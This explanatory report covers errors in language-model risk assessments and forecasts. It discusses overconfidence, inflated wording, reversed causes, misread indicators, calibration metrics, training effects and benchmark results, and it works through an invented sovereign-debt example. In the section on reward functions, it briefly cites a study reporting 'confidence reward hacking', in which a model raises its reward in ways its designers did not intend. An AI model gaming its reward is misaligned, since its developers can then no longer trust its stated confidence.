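# Errors of judgement in language-model risk assessments and forecasts: overconfidence, inflated wording, reversed causes and misread indicators

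## What a language model is asked for when it assesses a risk

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People who once used them mainly for drafting and summarising now also ask them about the future, such as whether a government will default on its debts or how badly a cyberattack could hurt a firm. The answer, called an assessment here, usually contains a number, an argument for it, an explanation of what is causing the danger, and some signs to watch.

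*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) documented demand for such assessments among policy-makers and company heads before there was much evidence that the assessments were good, and warned that few of these people knew how little they had been tested. The record has improved since. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) describes the standings on ForecastBench, a running comparison of human and machine forecasts. Its index gives 50 to someone who gives every event a 50% chance and 100 to a perfect forecaster. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction, typically score 68.9. The best specialised AI systems reach 68.8, and ordinary models without special tuning score a little over 61. The people and the machines answered different questions in different years, so the near-tie depends on a statistical adjustment. Still, language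 models are often useful for this work, which is partly why the errors described below are easy to miss.

### How the answer comes about

A language model might be asked "How likely is a sovereign debt crisis within twelve months?", where a sovereign debt crisis means, roughly, that a government cannot pay or refinance what it owes. The model receives the question as a string of tokens, which are words and pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. It produces "85%" in the same way as "unprecedented", by picking tokens that fit the preceding text. The probabilities it computes are for the next token, and none of them is the probability of a debt crisis.

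Many current systems, called agents, also search the web. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey of the field, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe the process as a loop. The initial state s₀ holds the question and the available information. At step k, the model chooses an action, such as a search or a calculation, and receives the result, and the system updates the state to sₖ₊₁. After K steps, the system takes its forecast from the final state. If K is 1 and the only permitted action is to answer, the process is the same as a plain chatbot reply. In a typical agent, the state is mostly a long text of notes and page extracts, which the model continues just as it would continue a bare question.

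*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (2026), by Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch, contains complete records of forecasting agents' runs. The researchers gave agents 1,417 questions from October 2025 and a frozen archive of web pages, so that no agent could look up the outcome. They prompted each agent to research the question, write a brief rationale and then give a probability between 0 and 100. A typical agent made 10 to 20 tool calls and read 5 to 20 pages in full in five or six minutes.

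One question was whether Nigeria's union of university lecturers would declare a nationwide strike of at least seven days, starting between 15 October and 31 December. A two-week warning strike had begun on 13 October. An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote that this strike already satisfied the condition. Two turns later it noticed that the strike had begun two days too early to count, and it searched for signs of a new one. It found the union president's threat that the next phase would be total, and his remark that the union would meet again before deciding. In its final rationale, the agent cited the threat but left out the remark. It gave a 72% probability of a qualifying strike, and 75% in a second run. The union suspended its strike on 22 October and called no other that qualified.

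The agent corrected one mistake and made another just by writing more text. Ordinarily, no separate step then compares the number with the prose. Developers can add such a step, and Liptay and colleagues list several additions that improve accuracy, including averaging several runs, adjusting numbers in the light of past results and looking for biases in the rationale. A chatbot might not do any of this when someone types in a question.

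The probability a model gives can conflict with its written reasoning. In *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*, Schwarz (2026) describes an agent forecasting whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's mayoral election. The agent found that 1.1 million had voted in the primary and that general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times the primary vote. It multiplied the two to get 1.34 million, but called the ratio "unstable across cycles" and gave a probability of 25%. More than two million people voted. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) records a similar inconsistency within the written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5, weighing rival public-health estimates, wrote that one estimate's correlation of 0.97 might reflect overfitting, meaning that a statistical model had matched old data too closely to be trusted on new data. It then cited the same correlation as a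 reason to give that estimate the most weight.

A forecast can also be poor when its rationale and its probability agree. In another of Schwarz's cases, an agent gave an 85% probability that the Argentine peso would lose at least 8% of its value by the end of the year. Its rationale matched that number, with seven sourced paragraphs arguing for the fall and a single bullet point on the possibility that an election eleven days away would reverse it. The election did reverse it, and the peso lost about 5%. These cases are hand-picked failures, so they do not show how often this happens. They do show that an agent can present a fluent argument and a probability together without having checked one against the other. Xu and colleagues add that the problem is especially hard to detect in forecasting, because nobody knows the outcome yet.

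### Forecasts, probabilities and risk scores

The debt question leaves open, for example, whether a restructuring that creditors accept counts as a crisis, or whether an emergency loan does. A forecast in the strict sense settles such matters beforehand. Xu and colleagues require a resolution criterion and a date, after which the outcome is either 1 or 0, and they exclude commentary that nobody could score. The criteria for the Nigerian strike ran to several hundred words and required 168 uninterrupted hours, a start inside the window, an official announcement and reports from at least two reputable outlets. Criteria this specific let anyone compare the 72% with what happened. Harford argues for testable forecasts because experts and language models are both good at justifying themselves plausibly, and an outcome helps readers judge the explanation as well as the number.

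Some probabilities, such as "a 30% chance of default before 2050", have a clear meaning but cannot be tested soon. Others concern events with no clear end point. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) asked models about the Middle East conflict of early 2026 as it unfolded, using 42 questions that could be compared with events and 5 exploratory ones. They warn against treating the answers to even those 42 as final labels, because the true answer to some questions about an unfinished war may be "not yet" rather than "no". A reader can check the reasoning behind either kind of probability, or its consistency with other probabilities, long before checking the probability itself.

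A risk score is a rating on a scale, such as 9 out of 10. Unless someone has defined the levels, a 9 may mean that the event is very likely, that it would be very bad, or a mix of the two, and no outcome could show that the score should have been a 7. A score's meaning also depends on which model produced it. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026), seven models from different companies scored 1,946 transcripts of conference calls between large American firms and analysts. Every model received the same definitions and scales and returned a score, a confidence level and a written justification. Across thirteen measures, including political and climate risk, the models' rankings of the transcripts had an average correlation of only 0.52, where 1 would be perfect agreement. About a third of the variation in scores came from differences between transcripts that the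 models agreed on. Another third came from some models scoring consistently higher or lower than others, and the rest came from models responding differently to particular transcripts. High stated confidence did not identify the scores on which the models agreed.

Averaging across the seven models made the rankings reliable, by a conventional standard, for ten of the thirteen measures, but made the levels reliable for only five. A risk score of "9 out of 10" is a claim about a level. The study used inexpensive models and asked them to describe texts rather than predict anything, so its findings apply to risk scores only by analogy. With newer models, the disagreement was smaller but still present.

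Better-defined scales may help models agree, though the evidence is mixed. *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization* (2025) had several models rate relations between pairs of countries on the Goldstein scale, an established measure that runs from conflict to cooperation, and found a pooled correlation of 0.88. It attributes this agreement to how well documented major diplomatic events are. But Boustanifar and Mansouri got their lowest agreement, 0.23, on the task with the most explicit rule, which was to count specific words and divide by the length of the text.

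Language models' risk scores are not always too high. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models mostly rated cybersecurity scenarios between 1 and 3, while human experts mostly chose 3 to 5. The experts' ratings are also opinions, so the gap does not establish who was right.

A user can sometimes test the order of a model's scores. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) asked models to score 35 Spanish shares between 0 and 1 on their expected return over the next month. In the simplest version of the prompt, the models chose their own variables and weights. Each month, the researchers simulated buying the five highest-scoring shares and betting against the five lowest. This tested the ranking against actual returns but did not establish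 what a score of 0.9 meant.

### An invented assessment

The following assessment and the country it describes are invented. The country's government has a programme with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to states in financial difficulty and sets conditions on how they run their economies. The question was how likely the country was to have a sovereign debt crisis within twelve months.

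A language model assessing a country's risk may be asked for a probability and a risk score, a description of the situation, a cause and an early warning sign. It might answer "85% likely, risk 9 out of 10", "The country faces an unprecedented and catastrophic unravelling", "The IMF programme is driving the crisis" and "The lengthening average duration of unemployment is an early warning of recession". These answers illustrate, in order, overconfidence, inflated wording, a reversed cause and a misread indicator.

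The 85% and the 9 may be overconfident, and "an unprecedented and catastrophic unravelling" may be inflated wording. The sentence about the IMF may reverse cause and effect, and the one about unemployment may rest on a misread indicator. These are only suspicions so far, and the 85%, for example, could be right.

**Overconfidence** is stated certainty greater than the accuracy achieved. It is judged against calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. A forecast of 2% can be as overconfident as one of 98%, because both are equally extreme. Usage varies, however. Schwarz describes an agent as underconfident because it gave an 8% chance that the UN Security Council would adopt a ceasefire resolution without an American veto, which the Council then did. He means that the agent did not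 trust its own argument, since it had named the route by which the resolution passed. But a probability of 8% expresses confidence that the event will not happen. One miss also proves little about calibration, because events given 8% should sometimes happen.

**Rhetorical inflation** is wording that is stronger than the evidence offered for the claim. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) proposes measures for the gap between a claim's wording and the knowledge behind it, and reports no earlier work that treated the two as a single measurable quantity. Dramatic framing does not always raise the forecast probability. FutureSearch's *Agents sometimes catastrophize* describes an agent that put the probability of a single American air or drone strike inside Venezuela at 15%, after listing obstacles such as Russian-supplied air defences. Liptay and colleagues found the same habit in their own review,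 where the agent imagines the most extreme version of an event, shows that it is unlikely, and then lowers the probability of the milder version too.

**Causal reversal** is the error of swapping cause and effect. IMF programmes and debt crises occur together, for example, and a text can present either as the cause of the other. *EpiQAL* (2026), a test of reasoning about epidemiology, also uses the label, for 291 of the 1,787 wrong answer options in one of its parts. That figure describes how the test was built and doesn't measure how often models make the error.

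A **misread indicator** is a coincident or lagging indicator that someone treats as an early warning. Leading indicators usually change before the event that people use them to track, coincident indicators change with it, and lagging indicators change afterwards.

These errors can reinforce one another. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in five countries like this one has a debt crisis, which is odds of 1 to 4, and that news of a downturn triples the odds to 3 to 4, or 43%. Suppose also that the IMF loan and the longer spells of unemployment both resulted from that downturn and carry no further information about default. If a model treats the unemployment figure as a new warning, the odds triple again to 9 to 4, or 69%. If it also takes the worsening economy as proof that the programme is doing the damage, and counts the programme as a separate cause, the odds reach 27 to 4, or 87%,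 because the estimate now counts the same downturn three times. After writing three warnings, a model can also easily go on to write "unprecedented" and then give a 9. Models don't write out this calculation, and the figures only illustrate how much the double counting could matter.

### Where the four names stand

This report's four names for these errors are not an established taxonomy, and most of the evidence appears under the names miscalibration, overclaiming, causal fallacy and stale anchoring. The closest to a joint study is *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which defines "epistemic overreach" as an explanation that implies more than the evidence can justify. It had three models write 14,922 explanations of unusual days in the sleep, activity or mood of American students, and scored the explanations for problems including unsupported causes, overconfident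 language and errors of timing. The main problem was unsupported causes, such as stress, rather than errors of timing. Giving the models more data did not reliably help, but telling them to stay within the data helped somewhat. The study is only partly relevant to risk assessment, because an unsupported cause is not the same as a reversed one, the explanations contained no forecasts, and the three models were small.

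Studies of forecasting classify the errors differently. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) scores written rationales for sixty patterns, including "Extreme Confidence". *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) names three faults: preferring unofficial reports to newer official statements, following a public consensus that turns out to be wrong, and applying correct evidence to the wrong case. Liptay and colleagues had expert forecasters examine 130 of their agent's weakest forecasts. The experts found serious reasoning errors in 24, mostly in judging what leaders wanted and whether they would do what they had announced.

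An assessment can avoid all four errors and still fail because the decisive fact never reached the model. Pilditch divides reasoning into selecting evidence and integrating it, and the four errors occur mostly in the integrating. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) took a model's 100 worst forecasts about company takeovers and had another model assign each a main cause. The second model attributed 60 of them to missing, stale or incorrect context, which the study counted separately from miscalibration. In one of these, the prompt described a bid that had lapsed in 2019 and omitted the live offer of 2025, and the model gave a 20% chance to a deal that went through.

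## Getting a number from the model, and why it is often too certain

Even when a model has all the relevant facts, the number it gives depends on how someone asks for it. The 85% in the invented assessment is a stated probability, which the model wrote as text. A user could also read the probabilities the model computes for its next token, repeat the question many times, or ask for a range or a rating. These methods measure different things, and the same model can look cautious by one and overconfident by another.

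### Five kinds of number

Asking a model to state a probability takes a single run and works with any chatbot, which helps explain why most forecasting research relies on this method. But the number can be ambiguous, because confidence in an answer differs from the probability of an event, as Dai, Teehan and colleagues explain in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026). A perfect system would be 100% confident in its answer to every maths problem, but it might still have to give a candidate a 60% chance of winning an election. A model that answers "no" with 90% confidence is giving the event a 10% chance.

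This confusion can distort a whole set of results. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) put 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi to five models. Each model had to answer yes or no and then give its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2, with extended reasoning, gave a number below 50 only once. If its numbers were probabilities of "yes", as instructed, it should have been right about 40% of the time, because it favoured "yes" almost every time and 40% of the events happened. Its answers were right 65% of the time, so it must often have answered "no" and then given its confidence in the "no". Nel treated the numbers as probabilities of "yes" and ranked GPT-5.2 as the worst calibrated of the five models, but the mix-up probably accounts for much of that result. Even if the numbers are read as confidence in whichever answer it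 gave, their average of 80% was well above its accuracy.

Researchers can read a model's token probabilities instead of asking it to write a number. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, turned American census records into short descriptions of people and asked 17 models questions such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The options were A and B, and the researchers compared each model's probabilities for those two letters. People with the same recorded traits earn different amounts, so a good answer is often a probability near the middle. Base models, which have only learned to continue raw text, gave probabilities too close to the middle. Instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests, gave probabilities too close to 0 or 1. When the researchers asked the instruction-tuned models to state a number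 instead, calibration improved substantially, but the numbers were slightly worse at separating likely cases from unlikely ones.

So the probabilities inside a model are not necessarily better than the ones it writes, and they are harder to get. The user has to reduce the question to a choice between a few tokens, for example by asking whether a proposed answer is true or false and reading the probability of "True". Many commercial services show too few of these probabilities, or none.

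Repeating a question ten times costs about ten times as much and shows how much the answer varies. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. The spread was a useful warning that the model was guessing. They also asked it how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, but the correct answer is 1. A model can therefore give consistent answers across runs and still be wrong. The agent in the Nigerian case gave 72% and 75% in two runs, and the strike did not happen.

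A user can ask a model for a range that should contain the true value of a quantity, such as the size of a bailout, 90% or 99% of the time. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs are Overconfident*, using estimation puzzles with answers in powers of ten, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. On average, the models' 99% ranges contained the truth only about 65% of the time. Asking for more certainty barely changed how often the ranges contained the truth. For GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, they did so 63% of the time when the researchers asked for 90% certainty, 59% for 95% and 64% for 99%. Ranges built from the same model's token probabilities did better, at 85%, 89% and 90% for the same three levels.

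Coverage alone is a poor test, because a wide enough range always contains the answer. Epstein and colleagues therefore used the Winkler score, which adds the width of the range to a penalty if the answer falls outside it. For a 99% range, missing the answer by one unit adds as much to the score as 200 units of extra width.

They also offer a hypothesis for why the ranges miss the truth too often. In each run, a model may consider only a slice of the possibilities it could infer and treat that slice as the whole. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, a "99% range" will contain the truth about 64% of the time and a "90% range" about 59%, which is close to the flat pattern in the data. If this is right, a user could recover a proper range by repeating the question many times and taking values near the outer edge of all the answers. The hypothesis fits the results but is not confirmed,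 and all the models were small.

A rating on a scale is hard to interpret because different models use the levels differently, as Boustanifar and Mansouri found. A range can show some of this uncertainty. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applied a statistical correction to models' ratings of texts to produce ranges with a target coverage of 90%. Most methods came close to the target when the models rated summaries but fell short when they rated reasoning. A model's 9 for the quality of a summary may therefore be more dependable than its 9 for the quality of an argument.

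### How training affects the number

Pretraining, the first stage of training, tends to make a model somewhat calibrated. Developers adjust the model to make real text as probable as possible. Suppose the model puts 80% of its probability on a group of outputs that make up only 70% of real text. Moving some of that probability to other outputs would improve its predictions, so training favours that change. Kalai and colleagues derive this result for one grouping of outputs, so it is a weak form of calibration.

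Histograms that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, provide some evidence for this. After pretraining, the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to the options in multiple-choice questions closely matched how often those options were correct. The match was worse after reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward some outputs over others. But the histograms cover only one model and one kind of question, and they show token probabilities rather than stated ones. The base models that Cruz and colleagues tested were also miscalibrated, but their probabilities were too cautious.

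Much of the later training uses human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and developers use their choices to train a second program, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly on the reward model. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, asked two models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10, before and after preference training. The ratings were fairly spread out before the training, but most were near the top of the scale afterwards.

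To find out why, Leng and colleagues took identical answers and attached a random confidence of 7 to 10 to one copy and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even when people had rejected the answer. The researchers then retrained a reward model to favour high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones, and used it to train language models. Calibration improved, while accuracy stayed about the same or rose. In one test on school maths problems, the average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank by 6.44 percentage points. Training on the same prompts with the old reward model worked less well, so the improvement came at least partly from the new reward model.

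This is good evidence that preference training can cause overconfidence, at least in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models that Leng and colleagues used. It is less clear where the reward models get their bias. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes this bias to human annotators who prefer confident, fluent answers, but does not test this. Leng and colleagues point out that preference data rarely contain explicit confidence ratings, so this explanation requires a preference for confident wording to carry over to numerical ratings, which is plausible but unproven.

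Tests that mark answers only as right or wrong also reward guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, so guessing is better than abstaining. If a wrong answer instead loses 1 point, the same guess earns 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4 points on average, so abstaining is better.

Kalai and colleagues propose putting a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. A guess with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

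p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, which does not fit its own formula), and the 30% guess loses 1.8 points on average. Of ten popular tests that they examined, nine graded answers as simply right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that developers who compete on such tests end up with models that guess.

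Their claim about competition rests on argument alone, but others have tested the effect of the reward experimentally. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models some reward for saying "I don't know" during training. A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This supports the claim that grading causes guessing. Guessing alone doesn't make a model overconfident, because it could guess and still say it was only 30% sure. But right-or-wrong grading ignores the stated confidence, so the reward does nothing to correct a model that guesses and says it is 90% sure.

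### Rewarding the number as well as the answer

An obvious remedy is to reward calibration directly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) does this with a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the best average score for stating the true probability. One such rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better. In a common version of the method, the model earns 1 point for a correct answer and loses the squared error of its stated probability.

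The guess in the earlier example has a 30% chance of being right. If the model states 30%, its average squared error is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, and it earns 0.30 − 0.21 = 0.09 points. If it states 90%, its average squared error is 0.57, and it loses 0.27 points. Guessing and stating 30% still scores better than saying nothing, but exaggerating now lowers the score. This scoring method suits forecasting better than a reward for abstaining, because a reader can usually do more with "30%" than with "I don't know".

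In practice, this method can correct a model's confidence only partly. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers per maths question from each of three models. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 50%, and wrong answers also received high confidence. They then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with the reward just described. Its calibration improved on average, but it became no better at giving correct answers more confidence than wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard maths test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

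Wang and colleagues explain this mathematically. Reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers that a model produces. The push towards any number equals the probability of producing it multiplied by the difference between its expected reward and the average reward. If a model writes "30%" once in a thousand answers, the push towards "30%" is tiny, however much better it would score.

To solve this, they first teach the model to use the whole scale. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own result (100% if correct, 0% if wrong). If the model solves a question 30% of the time, its correct answers get a target of 65% and its wrong answers 15%, so the average target is still 30%. They then train on equal numbers of examples for each target value. Across 16 tests and five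 versions of reinforcement learning, this preparation reduced calibration errors and helped separate right answers from wrong ones, with similar accuracy.

Other researchers have changed the training signal. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a form of the Brier score to the tokens that express confidence, and *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model states about its reasoning. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) examines rewards for correct answers that vary with stated confidence, and reports "confidence reward hacking", where a model raises its reward in a way its designers did not intend. Most of this work concerns questions that already have answers. Dai and colleagues cite recent attempts to train on the outcomes of real forecasts, where each event gives only one yes or no.

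A simpler possible explanation for the cluster of high numbers that Wang and colleagues found is that models imitate how people write numbers. People who argue that something is nearly certain often write "90%" or "95%", and seldom "63%". This is still a conjecture. The models in that study had also been trained further after pretraining, so the habit could have come from that stage. A direct test would be to change the numbers in the pretraining text and retrain a model.

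Long reasoning may also make a model too certain. A model that keeps writing can keep adding arguments for one side, as the agent did in its seven paragraphs on the fall of the Argentine peso. Nel found the worst calibration in the model with extended reasoning, but this is weak evidence because there was confusion over what the numbers meant. The models also came from different companies and differed in much more than how long they reasoned. Experiments that change only the prompt for the same model are more informative.

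### What a better prompt can do

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tried 38 prompts on four models and 100 questions about events in late 2024. The plain prompt asked only for a probability, and the others added an instruction. The table gives the average distance of the forecasts from 50% and the change in Brier score compared with the plain prompt, where a negative change is an improvement.

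| Added instruction | Average distance from 50% | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 points | – |
| Be cautious of overconfidence | 13.7 points | 0.000 |
| List pros and cons | 15.2 points | −0.009 |
| Imagine the forecast failed and explain why (premortem) | 15.4 points | −0.008 |
| Start from the base rate | 15.9 points | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | 17.2 points | −0.011 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | 19.9 points | +0.030 |

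Only the last change was statistically significant in the main analysis, and it made the forecasts worse. Bayesian reasoning here means starting with a probability and updating it on each piece of evidence. A prompt that had the model propose several answers, evaluate them and select one had a similar harmful effect. Reasoning step by step also moved the forecasts further from 50%, but without making them less accurate. Whether such a shift is a mistake depends on the evidence behind the forecast. The experiment did not examine whether one-sided arguments caused the shift.

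The base-rate instruction has the strongest evidence for a small benefit. It passed a simpler statistical test, as did asking in how many of 100 similar cases the event would happen. But the improvement was only 0.011 on Brier scores of around 0.21, and it disappeared in a second experiment that combined the instruction with step-by-step reasoning. That experiment also included two early reasoning models. None of its longer prompts reliably helped, and one written by superforecasters made the forecasts significantly worse.

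The warning against overconfidence had no effect, not even moving the forecasts towards 50%. This may be partly because most of the forecasts were already fairly close to 50%, which left less overconfidence to correct than in other studies. Nel told all five of his newer models to "be calibrated" and explained what that meant, but they were still overconfident. He did not test the models without the instruction, so it may have helped, but not enough. Recent agents that search the web may respond differently to all of these prompts.

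Careful wording is still worthwhile because it makes it possible to score a forecast. Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) run *LLM-SoccerArena*, an ongoing test of football forecasts. They register every match in advance with its scheduled time and the rule for settling the result. They count only the score after 90 minutes plus stoppage time, and ask separately which team will advance, because a knockout match can be a draw at that point and still produce a winner. They also record the model's overall confidence separately from its probabilities for each result, which avoids the confusion in Nel's data.

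### Rewriting the invented assessment

To replace "85% likely, risk 9 out of 10" with something that can be scored, a user might ask:

> Between 1 November 2026 and 31 October 2027, will the government either miss a payment on its foreign-currency bonds and fail to make it within the grace period, or complete a bond exchange that S&P, Moody's or Fitch classes as a default? A new IMF loan does not count by itself. If none of the three agencies has reported such an event by 14 November 2027, the answer is "no". What is the probability that the answer is "yes"?

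This settles whether to count emergency loans and restructurings that creditors accept. Before giving its probability, the model should say how often governments with IMF programmes have met the same conditions within a year, list the cases it is counting, and then give the best reasons to expect no default. Schoenegger and colleagues' results suggest that these steps will not improve the number much, but they give a reader something to check. If the base rate is 20%, as in the earlier invented figures, the odds of default start at 1 to 4. A probability of 85% means odds of almost 6 to 1, so the evidence about this country has to multiply the odds by about 23, and a reader can judge whether anything in the written case is that strong.

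The "9 out of 10" needs defined levels that separate likelihood from severity. There could be four: no default; a default in a year when the economy grows, or shrinks by less than 2%; a default with a fall of 2% to 5%; and a default with a larger fall. The question would also name the source for the growth figure, such as the IMF's estimate for 2027 in its April 2028 outlook. The model then gives a probability for each level. The four must add up to 100%, and the three default levels must add up to the answer to the first question. If the model gives an 85% chance of default but its default levels add up to 60%, a reader can see that the answers are inconsistent without waiting a year for the outcome.

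## Scoring the numbers against what happened

A single outcome proves little, so researchers score many forecasts together, using measures that separate overall accuracy from calibration.

### The measures, with an example

The Brier score, introduced in the last section, is the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

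Suppose a model gives each of ten events a 90% chance and six of them happen. Its Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. Each of the six events that happened contributes 0.1² = 0.01 and each of the other four contributes 0.9² = 0.81, for an average of 0.33. A forecast of 60% for every event would have scored better, at (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36)/10 = 0.24.

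A Brier score is hard to judge alone, because some sets of events are easier to predict than others. The Brier skill score compares it with the score of a simple forecast, usually one that gives every event the base rate:

skill = 1 − (Brier score of the model)/(Brier score of the base-rate forecast).

A skill score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always forecasting the base rate, and a negative score is worse. In the example it is 1 − 0.33/0.24 = −0.375. The comparison slightly understates the model's skill, because researchers usually calculate the base rate from the outcomes themselves, and nobody could have known it exactly in advance.

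Expected calibration error measures only calibration. Researchers sort the forecasts by probability into groups, often ten, and find the gap in each group between the average forecast and the share of events that happened. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The example has one group, where the average forecast was 90% and 60% of the events happened, so the error is 30 percentage points.

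A forecaster can have no calibration error and still be of little use. Always saying 60% gives an error of zero here, but it does not help anyone tell the six events that happened from the four that did not. A standard way of splitting the Brier score shows both qualities:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between the forecasts in each group and the frequency in that group, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall base rate. It is high when a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, and it depends only on the events. The ten forecasts at 90% have a reliability of 0.3² = 0.09, a resolution of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which gives 0.33 again.

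Suppose another model gives five of the ten events a probability of 80%, and four of them happen. It gives the other five 40%, and two of them happen. Its reliability is 0, its resolution is 0.04 and its Brier score is 0.20. It is as well calibrated as the person who always said 60%, but its skill is 0.17, compared with 0 for that person.

### Tests that found overconfidence

Nel tested five models on KalshiBench, a set of 300 prediction-market questions, and reported most of these measures. The questions closed in October and November 2025. The models received each question with its settlement rules, and Nel describes no search tool. Since 40% of the events happened, the base-rate forecast scored 0.24. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.227, a skill of 0.057. The other four models scored between 0.339 and 0.433, far worse than the base-rate forecast. Calibration errors ranged from 12.0 points for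 Claude to 39.5 for GPT-5.2.

Much of that spread probably comes from the mix-up described in the last section. GPT-5.2 seems to have given its confidence in its own answer instead of the probability of "yes", and the published counts suggest that three other models often did the same. A model that followed the instructions would give a number below 50 about as often as it answered "no". Claude's two counts were close, but DeepSeek-V3.2 answered "no" 204 times and gave a number below 50 only 42 times.

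| Model | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 | Published calibration error | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 12.0 points | 4.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 28.4 points | 9.4 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 29.8 points | 12.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 39.5 points | 14.8 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 29.7 points | 16.0 points |

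The last column largely avoids the problem. It counts both 90% and 10% as 90% confidence, and subtracts the share of answers that were right. By this measure, all five models were still overconfident, but by about 5 to 16 points. The finding that only Claude beat the base rate is also doubtful. If a model answered "no" and wrote 90, meaning a 10% chance of the event, and the event did not happen, the answer should have added 0.01 to the model's total, but Nel's reading adds 0.81.

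Chance also inflates calibration error in small samples, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 70% events won't happen exactly 70% of the time. With 300 questions spread across ten groups, as Claude's were, a perfectly calibrated model would show an average error of about 6 points, so half of Claude's 12-point error could be noise.

The low numbers are easier to interpret. When a model answers "no" and writes 4, the 4 is almost certainly the chance it gives the event, not its confidence in the answer. Qwen3-235B gave 73 events an average chance of 4%, and 36% of them happened. Claude gave 36 events an average chance of 5%, and 19% of them happened. Both models were too confident that these events would not happen.

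Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six models on 3,000 settled yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. They gave the models only the question, with no search access, and asked for a probability. About half of the questions had closed after the end of June 2025. On these, four Claude models did better than the base-rate forecast, scoring between 0.183 and 0.192 compared with about 0.216, a skill of roughly 0.11 to 0.15. The larger of two older Qwen models did about as well as the base rate, and the smaller one did worse.

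Claude Opus had a Brier score of 0.193, which is its reliability (0.012) minus its resolution (0.034) plus the uncertainty (0.215). The reliability term corresponds to a typical gap of about 11 percentage points between forecast and observed frequency. Perfect calibration would have lowered the score only to 0.181. The model's greater weakness was that it seldom separated likely events from unlikely ones, which no adjustment to its confidence would fix.

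Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, found an extreme case of poor separation in forecasts of armed conflict. She asked two older models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, whether deaths from fighting in a given country over a given 30 days would exceed 130% of their recent level. The models received only the country's name and the dates, could not search, and had to answer yes or no. Deaths exceeded that threshold in 132 of the 660 test cases, which came from 22 countries.

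Seven of the countries, including Myanmar, South Sudan and Yemen, get little English-language news coverage for the amount of violence they suffer. Llama answered "yes" in all 210 cases from these countries, and escalation happened in 53 of them. Four other countries, including Israel and Iran, get a lot of coverage for each violent event. GPT-4o answered "no" in all 120 cases from these countries and missed all five escalations.

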